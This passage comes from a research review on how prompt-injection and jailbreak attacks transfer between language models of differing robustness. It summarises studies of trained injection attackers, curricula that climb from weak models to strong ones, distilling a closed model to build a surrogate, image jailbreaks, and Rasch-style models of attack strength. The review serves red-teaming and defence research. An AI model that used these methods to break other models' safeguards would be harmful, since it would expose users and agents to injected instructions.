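3. Training makes the attacker more likely to write injections like those that succeeded.

Training used 310 cases from InjecAgent, and testing used 100 others. An attack succeeded if the first tool the target tried to use was the one the attacker wanted.

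Each attacker also trained against a second, easier model, because an attacker that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. The attackers trained against SecAlign and HoS had the undefended GPT-OSS-20B as their easier model, so their success rates of up to 99% on it aren't evidence of transfer.

The columns below show the version each attacker trained against, and the rows show the target. All three attackers trained against models set to low reasoning effort. "Low" and "medium" refer to the target's reasoning effort during the test, and all figures are percentages.

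| Target | Undefended, low | Undefended, medium | SecAlign, low | SecAlign, medium | HoS, low | HoS, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 98 | 47 | 99 | 97 | 99 | 82 |
| GPT-OSS-20B with SecAlign | 1 | 0 | 82 | 66 | 25 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B with HoS | 11 | 0 | 26 | 9 | 36 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | – | 24 | – | 75 | – | 57 |
| GPT-4o | – | 11 | – | 43 | – | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | 69 | – | 90 | – | 54 |
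| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 69 | 72 | 59 | 91 | 69 | 74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 45 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini have no effort setting, so their results appear only once.

At low effort, the attacker trained against SecAlign beat SecAlign 82% of the time, while the attacker trained against HoS beat HoS 36% of the time, so HoS is the more robust defence by this measure. Transfer was nearly equal in the two directions, with the HoS-trained attacker beating SecAlign 25% of the time and the SecAlign-trained attacker beating HoS 26% of the time. The HoS-trained attacker also did worse against SecAlign, the weaker defence, than against HoS. If training on a robust model simply produced stronger attacks, this attacker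 should have done better against SecAlign.

These results look more like the effect of fitting attacks to a particular defence. The published examples also suggest this, though there are only two pairs. In these pairs, the attacks from the SecAlign-trained attacker relied on repetition and were roughly three times as long as those from the HoS-trained attacker.

At medium effort, the SecAlign-trained attacker did best on all four models outside the GPT-OSS-20B family that any attacker beat more than 3% of the time. The HoS-trained attacker did worse than the undefended-trained one on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. This may be because it had fewer successes to learn from, since attackers succeeded in 40% of training attempts on HoS and 95% on SecAlign. But at low effort, the SecAlign-trained attacker did worst on both Gemini models.

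### Results that change with the training run

The 1% success rate of the undefended-trained attacker against SecAlign is less solid than it looks. The team also trained attackers against the three versions at medium effort, and one against GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed OpenAI model, at low effort. These are their success rates against targets at medium effort:

| Target | Trained on undefended | Trained on SecAlign | Trained on HoS | Trained on GPT-5.6 Luna |
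|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95% | 97% | 89% | 87% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with SecAlign | 27% | 85% | 46% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with HoS | 5% | 10% | 3% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1% | 6% | 6% | 36% |

Here the attacker trained against the undefended model succeeded against SecAlign 27% of the time. In the low-effort experiment, this attacker had trained alongside Llama 3.1 8B, while the other two had trained alongside GPT-OSS-20B. At medium effort, all the attackers trained alongside the same easier model, which may account for part of the change.

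Transfer from HoS to SecAlign is now much higher than the reverse, 46% compared with 10%. But the HoS-trained attacker succeeded in only 3.2% of its training attempts on HoS, so it must have learned mostly from the undefended model. Shilov and colleagues give the same explanation for why the SecAlign-trained attacker did better against HoS than the HoS-trained attacker did.

The HoS-trained attacker still beat SecAlign more often than the undefended-trained one, 46% of the time versus 27%. A little training against a robust model may have helped, but so may chance differences between training runs. When the team trained two attackers against a SecAlign version of Llama 3.3 70B, one reached 54% success in training and the other 87%. The reported standard errors of about one percentage point come from testing the same attacker five times, so they don't include this variation. Settling the question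 would require training several attackers per version.

### A cleaner test on Llama

The Llama experiments are easier to interpret because every attacker trained against one of the 70B versions had the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as its easier model. If attackers trained on the defended 70B versions succeed against the undefended one, their attacks have therefore really transferred.

The attacker trained against the SecAlign model beat the undefended model 99.4% of the time, while the attacker trained against the undefended model beat the SecAlign model only 3.8% of the time. However, the attacker trained against the undefended model also beat that model 99.4% of the time. Training against the more robust model therefore brought no measurable benefit against the weaker one, where both attackers were close to the maximum.

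The HoS-trained attacker had a 0.0% success rate against HoS during training, so it had effectively trained only on the 8B model. It still succeeded against the undefended 70B model 71.6% of the time. Much of the SecAlign-trained attacker's success against the undefended 70B model could therefore have come from training on the easier 8B model.

Training an attacker on a more robust model also did not help it beat an unfamiliar defence. Direct attacks succeed much less often on GPT-5.6 Luna (36%) than on Llama with SecAlign (82%). Yet when the team tested an attacker trained on Luna against the same Llama versions, it beat the undefended one 76% of the time but never beat the one with SecAlign.

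Incompetence probably isn't the main reason attacks on the defended models have low success rates. Llama completed 53.7% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks without a defence, 67.0% with SecAlign and 58.5% with HoS. But on AgentDyn, another test of agents, HoS lowered the completion rate from 33.7% to 18.3%, so incompetence may matter more on some tasks.

### Reaching a strong model through weaker ones

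Upward transfer can be rare and still give an attacker a foothold. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, trained an attacker against a sequence of increasingly robust OpenAI models. When they trained it directly against GPT-5.6 Luna or the more robust GPT-5.6 Terra, it never succeeded in later tests, because it had found no successful attacks to learn from. They then started with an easier model and measured how well the attacker did on the next one before training on it. These results are for software-repository tasks from AgentDyn:

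| Models trained on so far | New target | Success per attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 nano, Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.9% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 nano, Luna, Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.9% | 16.7% |

The first row represents no successes in 1,800 attempts. Adding Luna to the training sequence raised the attacker's success on Terra only slightly, but enough for training to continue. After further training on Terra itself, the attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 58.3% of cases, compared with 2.2% without the Luna stage.

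Sol is the most robust of the three GPT-5.6 models, and the team couldn't afford to train against it. Across all of AgentDyn, including task types absent from training, the attacks succeeded on Sol within ten attempts in only 7.3% of cases. Attacks that transfer this rarely would be poor on their own, but they could be a starting point for more training.

The choice of easy model also matters. When the team started with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5 nano, eventual success on Luna within ten attempts fell from 87.5% to 1.4%. In the one example the paper compares across attackers, the GPT-4o-mini attacker openly told the agent to abandon the user's task. The GPT-5 nano attacker and the attackers from later stages kept the user's task and presented the harmful action as part of it. This fits the earlier suggestion that weak models let attackers stop at crude attacks.

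Attacks from the Terra-trained attacker also worked on six models it had never trained on. Within ten attempts, they succeeded in 95.4% of cases on DeepSeek V4 Flash, the easiest of the six, and in 21.8% on Gemini 3.6 Flash, the hardest. On Terra itself, they succeeded in 45.0%. An attacker without this training almost never succeeded on any of them. A lower rate than Terra's does not show that a model is more robust than Terra, because the model may still be vulnerable to attacks developed against it. The Terra-trained attacker succeeded in 35.5% of cases on Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, but further training on Muse Spark raised that to 82.3%.

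The newly trained attacker also succeeded in 73.9% of cases on Muse Spark 1.3, a newer version that Meta describes as more resistant to prompt injection. The Terra-trained attacker succeeded in 22.0%. If Meta is right, the 73.9% rate shows strong transfer from a less robust model to a more robust one, though the similarity between the two versions probably helped.

### Attacks that keep adapting

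Some automated systems transfer strategies instead of finished attacks. PIMiner, introduced in *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), keeps notes on which strategies worked, on what kind of task and against which model. It built these notes by attacking GPT-5 nano, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using at most about 1,600 attempts in total. It then attacked other models without adding to its permanent notes.

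PIMiner's results don't measure pure transfer, because the attacker gets up to ten attempts at each test case, receives the target's responses, and can use what it learned from earlier cases on the same target. A test of 30 cases therefore allows up to 300 queries to the target.

Even with this help, PIMiner rarely succeeded against a target more robust than all its sources. On Claude Opus 4.5, it succeeded in one of 21 cases from Gray Swan's 2026 competition and one of 30 from AgentDojo. On the same two tests, it succeeded in 76% and 87% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 62% and 53% against GPT-5.1. PIMiner had already practised on Sonnet 4.5, so the 43% and 40% reported for that model aren't evidence of transfer to a new one.

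A separate experiment shows more clearly what the notes contribute. The team gave them to PAIR, which doesn't otherwise remember earlier cases, and used it to attack GPT-4o-mini. With Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the attacks, the success rate rose from 14% to 52%. The notes came largely from attacks on more robust models, and they clearly helped against this weaker one. But they also included attacks on GPT-5 nano, and nobody tested notes from robust and weak models separately, so the gain may not depend on how robust the source models were.

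### Small models as practice for large ones

Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, examined an even simpler kind of transfer. Their attacker doesn't write new jailbreaks. It learns which of 70 known ones to use, much as a gambler might learn which slot machines pay out most often:

1. Start with an equal chance of choosing each jailbreak.
2. Apply one to a harmful request and check whether the model complies.
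3. Give successful jailbreaks a higher chance of being chosen next time.
4. After about 9,000 requests, use the learned preferences on another model.

Preferences learned on Gemma 3 12B worked 87% of the time on Gemma 3 27B, two percentage points less often than preferences learned on the 27B model itself. Those learned on Gemma 3 4B worked about 82% of the time. Transfer from large models to small ones was similar. Preferences learned on Llama 3.3 70B worked between 83% and 91% of the time on five smaller models.

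The Gemma results show that attacks transfer from smaller models to larger ones, but not necessarily from less robust models to more robust ones, because a larger model may be less robust. In *SoK*'s direct attacks, the 13 methods succeeded an average of 61.8% of the time against Qwen3-235B and 41.6% against Llama 3 8B, which has about one-thirtieth as many parameters.

High transfer is also unsurprising when targets are easy to jailbreak. Across the 15 models that Shukla and colleagues tested, harmful requests worked 44% of the time with no jailbreak, and one well-known jailbreak raised the average to about 73%. An attacker that learned to prefer that jailbreak on one model would do well on most of the others.

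GPT-OSS-20B was an exception. That same jailbreak worked on it only 6% of the time, while an attacker that learned on GPT-OSS-20B reached 49%. An attacker that learned to favour the usual jailbreaks on an easier model could therefore do badly on GPT-OSS-20B.

In a small test on a closed model, preferences learned on Llama 3.1 8B worked 21% of the time on xAI's Grok. The success rate varied considerably with the model's settings and the time of day. Closed services may also filter requests before they reach the model, so the result measures the whole service and can't show how robust Grok itself is.

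## When similarity between models matters more than robustness

The similarity between the two versions of Muse Spark probably helped attacks transfer from the older one to the newer one. Studies have found that jailbreaks transfer more predictably between models that represent ordinary text in similar ways, and that models built on the same pretraining run are vulnerable to almost the same jailbreaks. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why attacks transfer better in one direction than the other, but it affects whether they transfer at all. A weak surrogate that closely resembles the target may be more useful to an attacker than a robust one that doesn't.

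### Strength and similarity as predictors

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 known jailbreak methods to each of 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers from every model to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts. Another language model scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request).

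A jailbreak's strength on a model is its average score over the ten answers, and its success is the highest of the ten scores. A prompt that scores 0 nine times and 1 once therefore has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores included both a 0 and a 1.

To measure how similar two models are, the team used only harmless prompts:

1. Give both models the same 10,000 prompts and record each model's internal state at the end of each prompt, about four-fifths of the way through its layers.
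2. In each model, find the 100 other prompts whose internal states are closest to that of a given prompt. These are its nearest neighbours.
3. Count the neighbours that appear on both models' lists and divide by the number that appear on either list, taking all the prompts together.

If two models agree on 50 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, their lists together contain 150 different prompts, so the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Few pairs of models in the study scored above 0.5.

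The team then measured how well a jailbreak's strength on the source predicts its success on the target, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that failed. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect prediction.

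No pair of highly similar models had a low AUROC, though some dissimilar pairs had a high one. Similar internal states therefore seem to be enough for jailbreaks to transfer, but they aren't always necessary. Similar gradients likewise help attacks transfer between image classifiers. The relationship between similarity and AUROC was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

These results can't show whether transfer is stronger in one direction. Twenty models give 380 ordered pairs, but Angell and colleagues averaged the AUROCs for the two directions of each pair. Reporting them separately wouldn't settle the question, because AUROC depends only on how the jailbreaks rank. It can be as high for a target that 5% of them work on as for one that 50% work on. This is useful for studying similarity, since a target's weakness alone doesn't raise the score.

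### Making a surrogate more like its target

Similar models often come from the same developer and have had similar safety training, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that similarity causes transfer. To test whether it does, the team made some models more similar through distillation, which trains a "student" model to imitate the answers of a "teacher" model. The student was the surrogate and the teacher was the target of the attacks.

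The student learned from the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, so an attacker could train a student on a closed model's answers in the same way while looking like an ordinary user. To keep the student from losing its safety training, the team also trained it on 5,120 of its own refusals.

Distilling Gemma 2 27B into Qwen2.5 14B raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the number of neighbours they shared rose from about 44 in every 100 to about 59. In the other two pairs, Llama 3.1 8B into Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 7B into Llama 3.2 3B, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Distilling one Llama model into another barely changed their similarity, perhaps because models in one family already have so much training in common.

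After distillation, jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher in all three pairs. This held for every minimum strength the team tried, from 0.5 to 0.9, with both the fixed set of 10,329 prompts and new attacks optimised on the student.

The result for the fixed set has another possible explanation. The prompts and the target stayed the same, so distillation can only have changed which prompts counted as strong on the student. Greater similarity would improve that selection. But if the added refusals made the student harder to jailbreak, fewer prompts would pass the minimum and those that did would be stronger, which could also raise the transfer rate. Training a second student on the same refusals but a different teacher's answers would help separate the two effects.

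Angell's measure of similarity needs access to a model's internal states, which closed models don't provide. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) compared 82 models from 24 providers using only their answers. Models that gave similar answers tended to be about equally easy to jailbreak, and answers to harmless questions predicted this about as well as answers to a typical category of harmful ones.

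Helm's team tested whether defences transfer between models, but didn't test attacks. A defence tuned on one model helped more on models that answered similarly. Using the defence tuned on the most similar model cut the attack success rate by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 for one tuned on a model from the same provider. Those figures come from a simple check for refusal phrases. When a language model judged the answers, the reductions were 22.1 and 21.2 points. Similar behaviour may be a slightly better guide than a shared developer to whether a defence will transfer, but a separate test would be needed to show the same for attacks.

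### The same data but a different training run

Many companies build products by fine-tuning an open-weight model on their own data. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) made five fine-tuned versions of each of eight open-weight chat models. Jailbreaks developed on the original model transferred to its fine-tuned versions significantly better than jailbreaks developed on unrelated models did. But with a standard automated method, jailbreaks developed on the original worked on its fine-tuned versions only 9% to 40% of the time, depending on the original model, compared with 30% to 70% for jailbreaks developed directly on those versions.

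Unrelated models differ in their data, design and safety training, so this comparison can't show what the fine-tuned versions inherit. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, separated some of these causes. They started with 75 models that other researchers had trained from scratch, three on each of 25 collections of pretraining data. The three models in each group differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data. Chang's team then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models with a billion parameters each.

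Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. A model's vulnerability to a prompt is the share of its answers that aren't refusals. The team correlated these shares between pairs of models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt.

| What the two models share | Correlation in vulnerability | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over | Success kept by the top tenth |
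|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| The same data, but different runs | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 91.9% |

A jailbreak is reliable if it works on a model at least 90% of the time, and it transfers if it is also reliable on the other model. The last column covers the 10% of prompts that work best on one model. It shows their success rate on the other model divided by their success rate on the first.

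Most of the difference comes from the pretraining run. A new run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. Even repeating a run with the same seed gave models that correlated at 0.844, because small differences in hardware calculations build up during training. The pattern of weaknesses is so distinctive that 50 random prompts identified a model's pretraining run from 75 candidates 98% of the time.

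The data mattered more for how often a model broke, accounting for 49% of the variation, while the pretraining run accounted for 32% and the order of the safety training for 19%. A model's robustness and its particular weaknesses therefore have partly separate causes, and two equally robust models can fall to different jailbreaks.

All of these models are small and come from one family, so the differences between runs may be smaller or larger in bigger models. The automatic judge also missed many refusals, and correcting for its errors lowered the estimate of average vulnerability from 53% to 28%. But when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, models from the same run still agreed more closely than models from different runs.

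### Shared weaknesses and peculiar ones

Even models trained on different data had a correlation of 0.779, so much of their vulnerability is shared. Some jailbreak templates are strong against almost any model, and models refuse some requests more readily than others. To separate out these general effects, Chang and colleagues used 1,212 prompts that combined 91 templates with 300 requests. In each model, they split a prompt's vulnerability into parts:

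vulnerability = model's average + template effect + request effect + remainder

Suppose attack prompts succeed against a model 40% of the time on average. A strong template adds 30 percentage points and a very harmful request subtracts 10, so the expected success rate for that combination is 60%. If the actual rate is 85%, the extra 25 points are specific to that pairing of template and request.

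On these prompts, the correlation between two models was 0.210 higher when they came from the same run than when they came from different runs. The difference grew to 0.525 after the team removed the template and request effects. Runs therefore differ mostly in how particular templates combine with particular requests, while the general strength of a template is more widely shared.

This helps explain why the most effective tenth of prompts kept over 90% of their success on any other model, yet the single best template often changed. The top template stayed the best in 67% of model pairs when only the order of the safety training differed, and in 27% when the models came from different pretraining runs. A template that leads another by 10 to 20 points on one model loses that lead 25% of the time on a model from another run, compared with 2% within the same run.

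It also suggests when a robust source should help. Suppose each attack has a score on each model, measured in standard deviations above the average attack, and that scores on the source and target have a correlation of r. If the relationship is linear, then

expected score on the target = r × score on the source

Suppose an attack needs a score of 2 to beat a robust source and 1 to beat a weak one. If the robust source's correlation with the target is 0.4 and the weak source's is 0.9, an attack that just beats the robust source has an expected score of 0.8 on the target, and one that just beats the weak source has an expected score of 0.9. The weak source is slightly better because it is much more like the target. If both sources had the same positive correlation with the target, the expected score would be twice as high for the robust one. If both correlations were zero, neither source would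 be useful.

### Images that jailbroke only one model

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 40 models that accept both images and text. The team adjusted the pixels of an image until a model shown that image would answer harmful requests. This worked on every model they attacked, but the images had little or no effect on other models. Transfer was no better when the two models shared an image encoder or an underlying language model, or when the team optimised one image against eight models at once.

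Safety training didn't affect transfer either. But the team broke each model in fewer than 500 steps, with or without safety training, so none of the source models was robust to this attack. The study therefore can't show whether images that broke a robust model would have transferred better.

The images transferred partly between near-copies. When the target had the same starting weights as the source but some extra training data, an image raised the target's average harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the source. Further training weakened the effect. When the target had gone through its training data three times instead of once, the attack raised its score only from 30% to about 40%. An image optimised against eight near-copies transferred strongly to a ninth, unless the ninth had been through a different sequence of training stages.

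Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image gives an attacker too much freedom. The attacker can adjust hundreds of thousands of pixel values, while an automated text attack may change only 20 words or word fragments. That freedom lets the attacker find an image that exploits quirks of one model, or of eight, without relying on anything that other models share.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on internal states

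*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that attacks on a model's input can transfer because different models learn to treat inputs in similar ways. Attacks on a model's internal representation, the list of numbers it converts an input into, usually fail to transfer because each model arranges those numbers differently.

Their simplest example has two models that always give the same output. The first turns an input x into a representation φ(x) and multiplies it by a set of weights w:

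output = w · φ(x)

The second model rotates the representation and rotates its weights to match, so the rotations cancel out. Any change to x therefore affects both models' outputs equally. But if an attacker adds the same δ directly to each model's representation, the first model's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w₂ · δ, where w₂ is the rotated weights. If w is (1, 0), w₂ is (0, 1) and δ is (−3, 0), the first output falls by 3 and the second doesn't change.

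With a random rotation, the attack is as likely to push the second model the wrong way as the right way. The average size of its effect, relative to its effect on the first model, is about

√(2 / (πH))

where H is the number of entries in the representation. Llama 3 8B has 4,096, which gives about 1.2%.

The paper acknowledges that real models differ by more than a rotation, so the team also ran experiments. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Changes to the pixels transferred between them, while changes to the internal representations mostly didn't. Similarly, language model attacks that inserted numbers directly into a model's internal representation failed on independently developed models but worked across 13 versions of one Llama model, 12 of them fine-tuned. The average cosine similarity between the representations was above 0.9 for the Llama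 versions and below 0.05 for the independent models.

This is a stricter kind of similarity than the one Angell's team measured. Rotating a representation leaves every prompt's nearest neighbours unchanged, so the two models in the example would score a perfect 1 on the neighbour measure. Text jailbreaks would transfer between them perfectly, but internal attacks probably wouldn't transfer at all.

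The theory fits image jailbreaks less well, because an image is also an input, and altered images do transfer between classifiers. Gupta and colleagues reply that the language model receives an image only after a component called a projector has converted it into the model's internal format, and that each model's projector does this differently. They found that no pair of models they compared had similar representations just after the projector. Text jailbreaks did transfer between models of this type, though success ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the target.

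### Image jailbreaks that transfer

Later work showed that image jailbreaks can transfer between models that aren't near-copies. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) optimised a single image on one open-weight model and tried it on five others. On one set of harmful requests, the attack succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 6% for the plain requests. Part of the gain came from rewording the requests, which was also part of the attack. Across four of the five models, the reworded requests alone succeeded about a quarter of the time, mostly because one model was very weak. Adding the image raised this to 58%. On three small commercial models, the full attack raised success only from 20% to 32%. More recently, *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) described images made with an open model that get past the safeguards of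 Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Cui's team restricted the kinds of image that the optimisation could produce, and their results support the idea that too much freedom had been the problem. On another set of requests, removing the restrictions raised success on the surrogate from 82% to 90% but lowered average success on four other models from 72% to 52%. An attacker can therefore at least partly overcome the separate projectors that Gupta's team blamed.

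Attacks still transferred less well from LLaVA-1.6 than from the other surrogates Cui and colleagues tried. They attribute this to the weak safety training of its language model. In one test, LLaVA-1.6 complied with 80% of the harmful requests without any attack. As in the red-teaming competitions, attacks on a weak model may succeed before they are strong enough to work on other models.

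## What the cases share and which explanations fit

In almost every comparison so far, attacks transferred from robust models to weak ones more often than the reverse. The results are much less consistent on whether a robust source yields better attacks on a given target. Only some of the studies can show whether attacks transfer more often than the target's vulnerability alone would predict.

| Study | Kind of attack | Attacks counted | Is downward transfer higher than upward? | Is a robust source better for the same target? | Does transfer exceed what the target's vulnerability predicts? |
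|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Defense That Attacks* | Altered images | All | Yes | Yes | Yes, for about half of the downward advantage |
| Fenaux and colleagues | Altered images | All | Yes | Only for robust targets | Only between models with the same kind of training |
| Springer and colleagues | Altered images, slightly robust sources | All | Not measured | Yes | Not measured |
| Korgul and colleagues | Injections from one shared set | Successes only | Yes, but the arithmetic guarantees it | Yes, when the source is GPT-5 | Yes, equally in both directions |
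| Zou and colleagues | Attacks on agents, written by people | Successes only | Yes | Yes | Not measured |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Injections written by people | Successes only | Yes | Yes, for nearly every target | Yes |
| Shilov and colleagues | Injections from trained attackers | All | Yes against undefended models, no between two defences | Mixed | No, for the undefended Llama |
| Chang and colleagues | Known jailbreaks | All | Not measured | Not measured | Yes, mostly between models from one pretraining run |

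In all three studies that counted only successful attacks, attacks transferred more from robust models to weak ones than the reverse, while the studies that counted every attack disagree. The counting rule may explain part of the pattern. But those three studies all tested AI agents, and most of the others tested image classifiers, so the kind of attack could matter too. The transfer ratio in *SoK* doesn't answer any of the three questions, because a high ratio may only mean that the source model was hard to attack.

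### Strengths and thresholds

In the simplest explanation, every attack has a strength and every model has a threshold. An attack succeeds when its strength exceeds the model's threshold, and a robust model has a high threshold.

Suppose 100 attacks have strengths from 1 to 100, and an attack breaks a model if its strength exceeds the model's threshold. A weak model has a threshold of 25, so 75 attacks break it. A robust model has a threshold of 75, so 25 attacks break it, and all 25 also break the weak model. Transfer from the robust model to the weak one is therefore 25 out of 25, or 100%, while transfer from the weak model to the robust one is 25 out of 75, or 33%.

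The robust model also looks like the better source of attacks on other targets. Suppose a third model has a threshold of 50, so half of the 100 attacks break it. All 25 attacks that beat the robust model work on it, compared with 50 of the 75 (67%) that beat the weak one. Under this account, the answer to all three questions in the table is therefore "yes", even though nobody developed the attacks on the robust model and it has nothing in common with the other models. The attacks that beat it transfer better only because they are the strong ones.

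Taken literally, the account also implies that every attack that breaks a robust model also breaks any weaker one. TRAP's results include exceptions, but some of them may be due to chance, and a fair version of the account has to allow for that.

### Adding chance with the Rasch model

The Rasch model comes from test theory, where it compares a student's ability with the difficulty of an exam question. Applied to attacks, it becomes

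log-odds of success = attack strength − model robustness

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 75% chance has odds of 3. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Writing s for strength and r for robustness, and solving for the probability, gives

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − r))

An attack whose strength equals the model's robustness works half the time. One that is 2 units stronger works 88% of the time, and one that is 2 units weaker works 12% of the time.

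*CWE-bench* (2026) applies this formula to AI agents attempting 250 security tasks, with the agent's ability in place of s and the task's difficulty in place of r. Every agent attempted every task four times, so the agents rank in the same order by fitted ability as by success rate. Likewise, if every model faces the same attacks, a Rasch fit won't change which model ranks as the most robust. But it does put attacks and models on one scale, which gives a predicted success rate for each attack on each model.

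Suppose a pool contains 100 ordinary attacks with a strength of 0 and 100 strong attacks with a strength of 2. The weak model has a robustness of 0 and the robust model a robustness of 2. The expected successes are:

| | Weak model | Robust model | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacks | 50 | 12 | 6 |
| Strong attacks | 88 | 50 | 44 |
| Total | 138 | 62 | 50 |

Of the 62 attacks that succeed on the robust model, 50 (81%) also succeed on the weak one, while those 50 are only 36% of the 138 that succeed on the weak model. The asymmetry remains when chance is added, and explaining it still doesn't require the robust model to have any special property. Strong attacks make up half of the pool, but 64% of the successes on the weak model and 81% of those on the robust one.

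The model also predicts that attacks from a robust source should work better on weaker models than on the source itself. When rerun, the 62 attacks that beat the robust model should beat it again only about 43% of the time, although they beat the weak model 81% of the time. In the 2026 competition, attacks found on Claude Opus 4.5 worked on it again at least 50% of the time and on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Most of that range fits the prediction. The 44% is slightly too low, since every other model was less robust than Opus, but with so few attacks the difference could easily be chance.

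A stricter test is invariant comparison, a property described in *Rigorous statistical analysis of HTTPS reachability* (2017), which uses Rasch models to study web connections. If it holds, the gap in log-odds between two models is the difference in their robustness, whichever attack is used. The order of the models by robustness must therefore be the same under every attack, and the order of the attacks by strength must be the same against every model.

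### What researchers found when they fitted such models

Helm and colleagues came closest to testing the Rasch model on jailbreaks. Their data covered 79 AI models and 2,622 attack prompts. They repeatedly fitted the Rasch model to 50 of the AI models, then predicted the overall ASR of the other 29 from their responses to a few prompts. With five prompts, the predictions were off by an average of 12.5 percentage points.

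Combining the Rasch prediction with a prediction based on how similarly the models answered and with the raw success rate on the same five prompts reduced the error to 10.8 points. Similarity therefore seems to carry some information that a single robustness score misses, although the raw success rate may account for part of the improvement. With ten or more prompts, the Rasch model alone did better than similarity alone. That is encouraging for the threshold account, but the task was to predict how often a model breaks, and a method can do that well while being wrong about which attacks break the model.

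Two other studies fitted a more flexible version, which adds a slope for each attack:

log-odds of success = slope × (attack strength − model robustness)

An attack with a steep slope succeeds against nearly every weak model and almost no robust one, while an attack with a shallow slope has moderate success against both. The Rasch model is the special case where all slopes are equal.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Statistical tests rejected equal slopes on all eight, and the slopes within each benchmark varied by roughly a factor of ten. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, also found large differences in slope across six benchmarks, including one of adversarial conversations written by people. Their fitted models closely reproduced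 the average result on each test item, but this is easy to achieve when each item has its own parameters.

A single robustness score also summarized results across benchmarks poorly. In the tests by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, one trait explained 47% of the variation in the models' scores, and three traits explained 77%. Some of this is expected because the benchmarks also covered truthfulness and unnecessary refusals. But even the benchmarks of harmful requests didn't all measure the same trait. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89, while AdvBench measured a different trait that had a correlation of 0.65 with theirs.

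Most of these benchmarks use plain harmful requests, and none of the three studies compared attacks by the model they were developed on. The studies can show whether one scale is enough, but not why attacks developed on robust models transfer better.

*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) used a close relative of the Rasch model on jailbreaks, with separate effects for the model, prompt, attack strategy and input format. The advantage of one format over another shrank or reversed for certain models. For Qwen VL Plus, the shift cut the odds of success about thirtyfold (3.39 in log-odds), so a jailbreak in that format can't have the same strength against every model.

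### Results that a single scale can't explain

The best-known difficulty for the threshold account is that attacks made on standard surrogates work better against standard targets than attacks made on robust surrogates. On CIFAR-10, Fenaux's team found that attacks from standard surrogates lowered these targets' accuracy by 71 points, compared with 21 for the median robust surrogate. Robust surrogates did better against robust targets. If one kind of surrogate simply produced stronger attacks, it should have done better against both kinds of target.

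This result is weaker evidence against the threshold account than it appears, because unequal slopes could produce it. Attacks from standard surrogates would need steep slopes, so that they fool most standard models but few robust ones, and attacks from robust surrogates would need shallow slopes. However, the threshold account doesn't explain why the slopes would differ in this way, and with only two kinds of target, slopes can be chosen to fit almost any pattern of this type.

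A reversal in the order of the targets is harder to explain away. If each model had a single robustness threshold, an attack of any strength and slope should work at least as often on the less robust model. In *Defense That Attacks*, standard targets lost 58% of their correct answers to attacks from standard surrogates, while robust targets lost only 25%. With attacks from robust surrogates, standard targets lost 66% and robust targets lost 80%. No single threshold for each model can produce both results, because which group is more robust depends on which surrogates the attacks came from.

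Shilov's team found a similar reversal with language models at low reasoning effort, where each attacker did better against the defence it had trained on than against the other one. The reversal didn't recur at medium effort, so it is weaker evidence than the image result.

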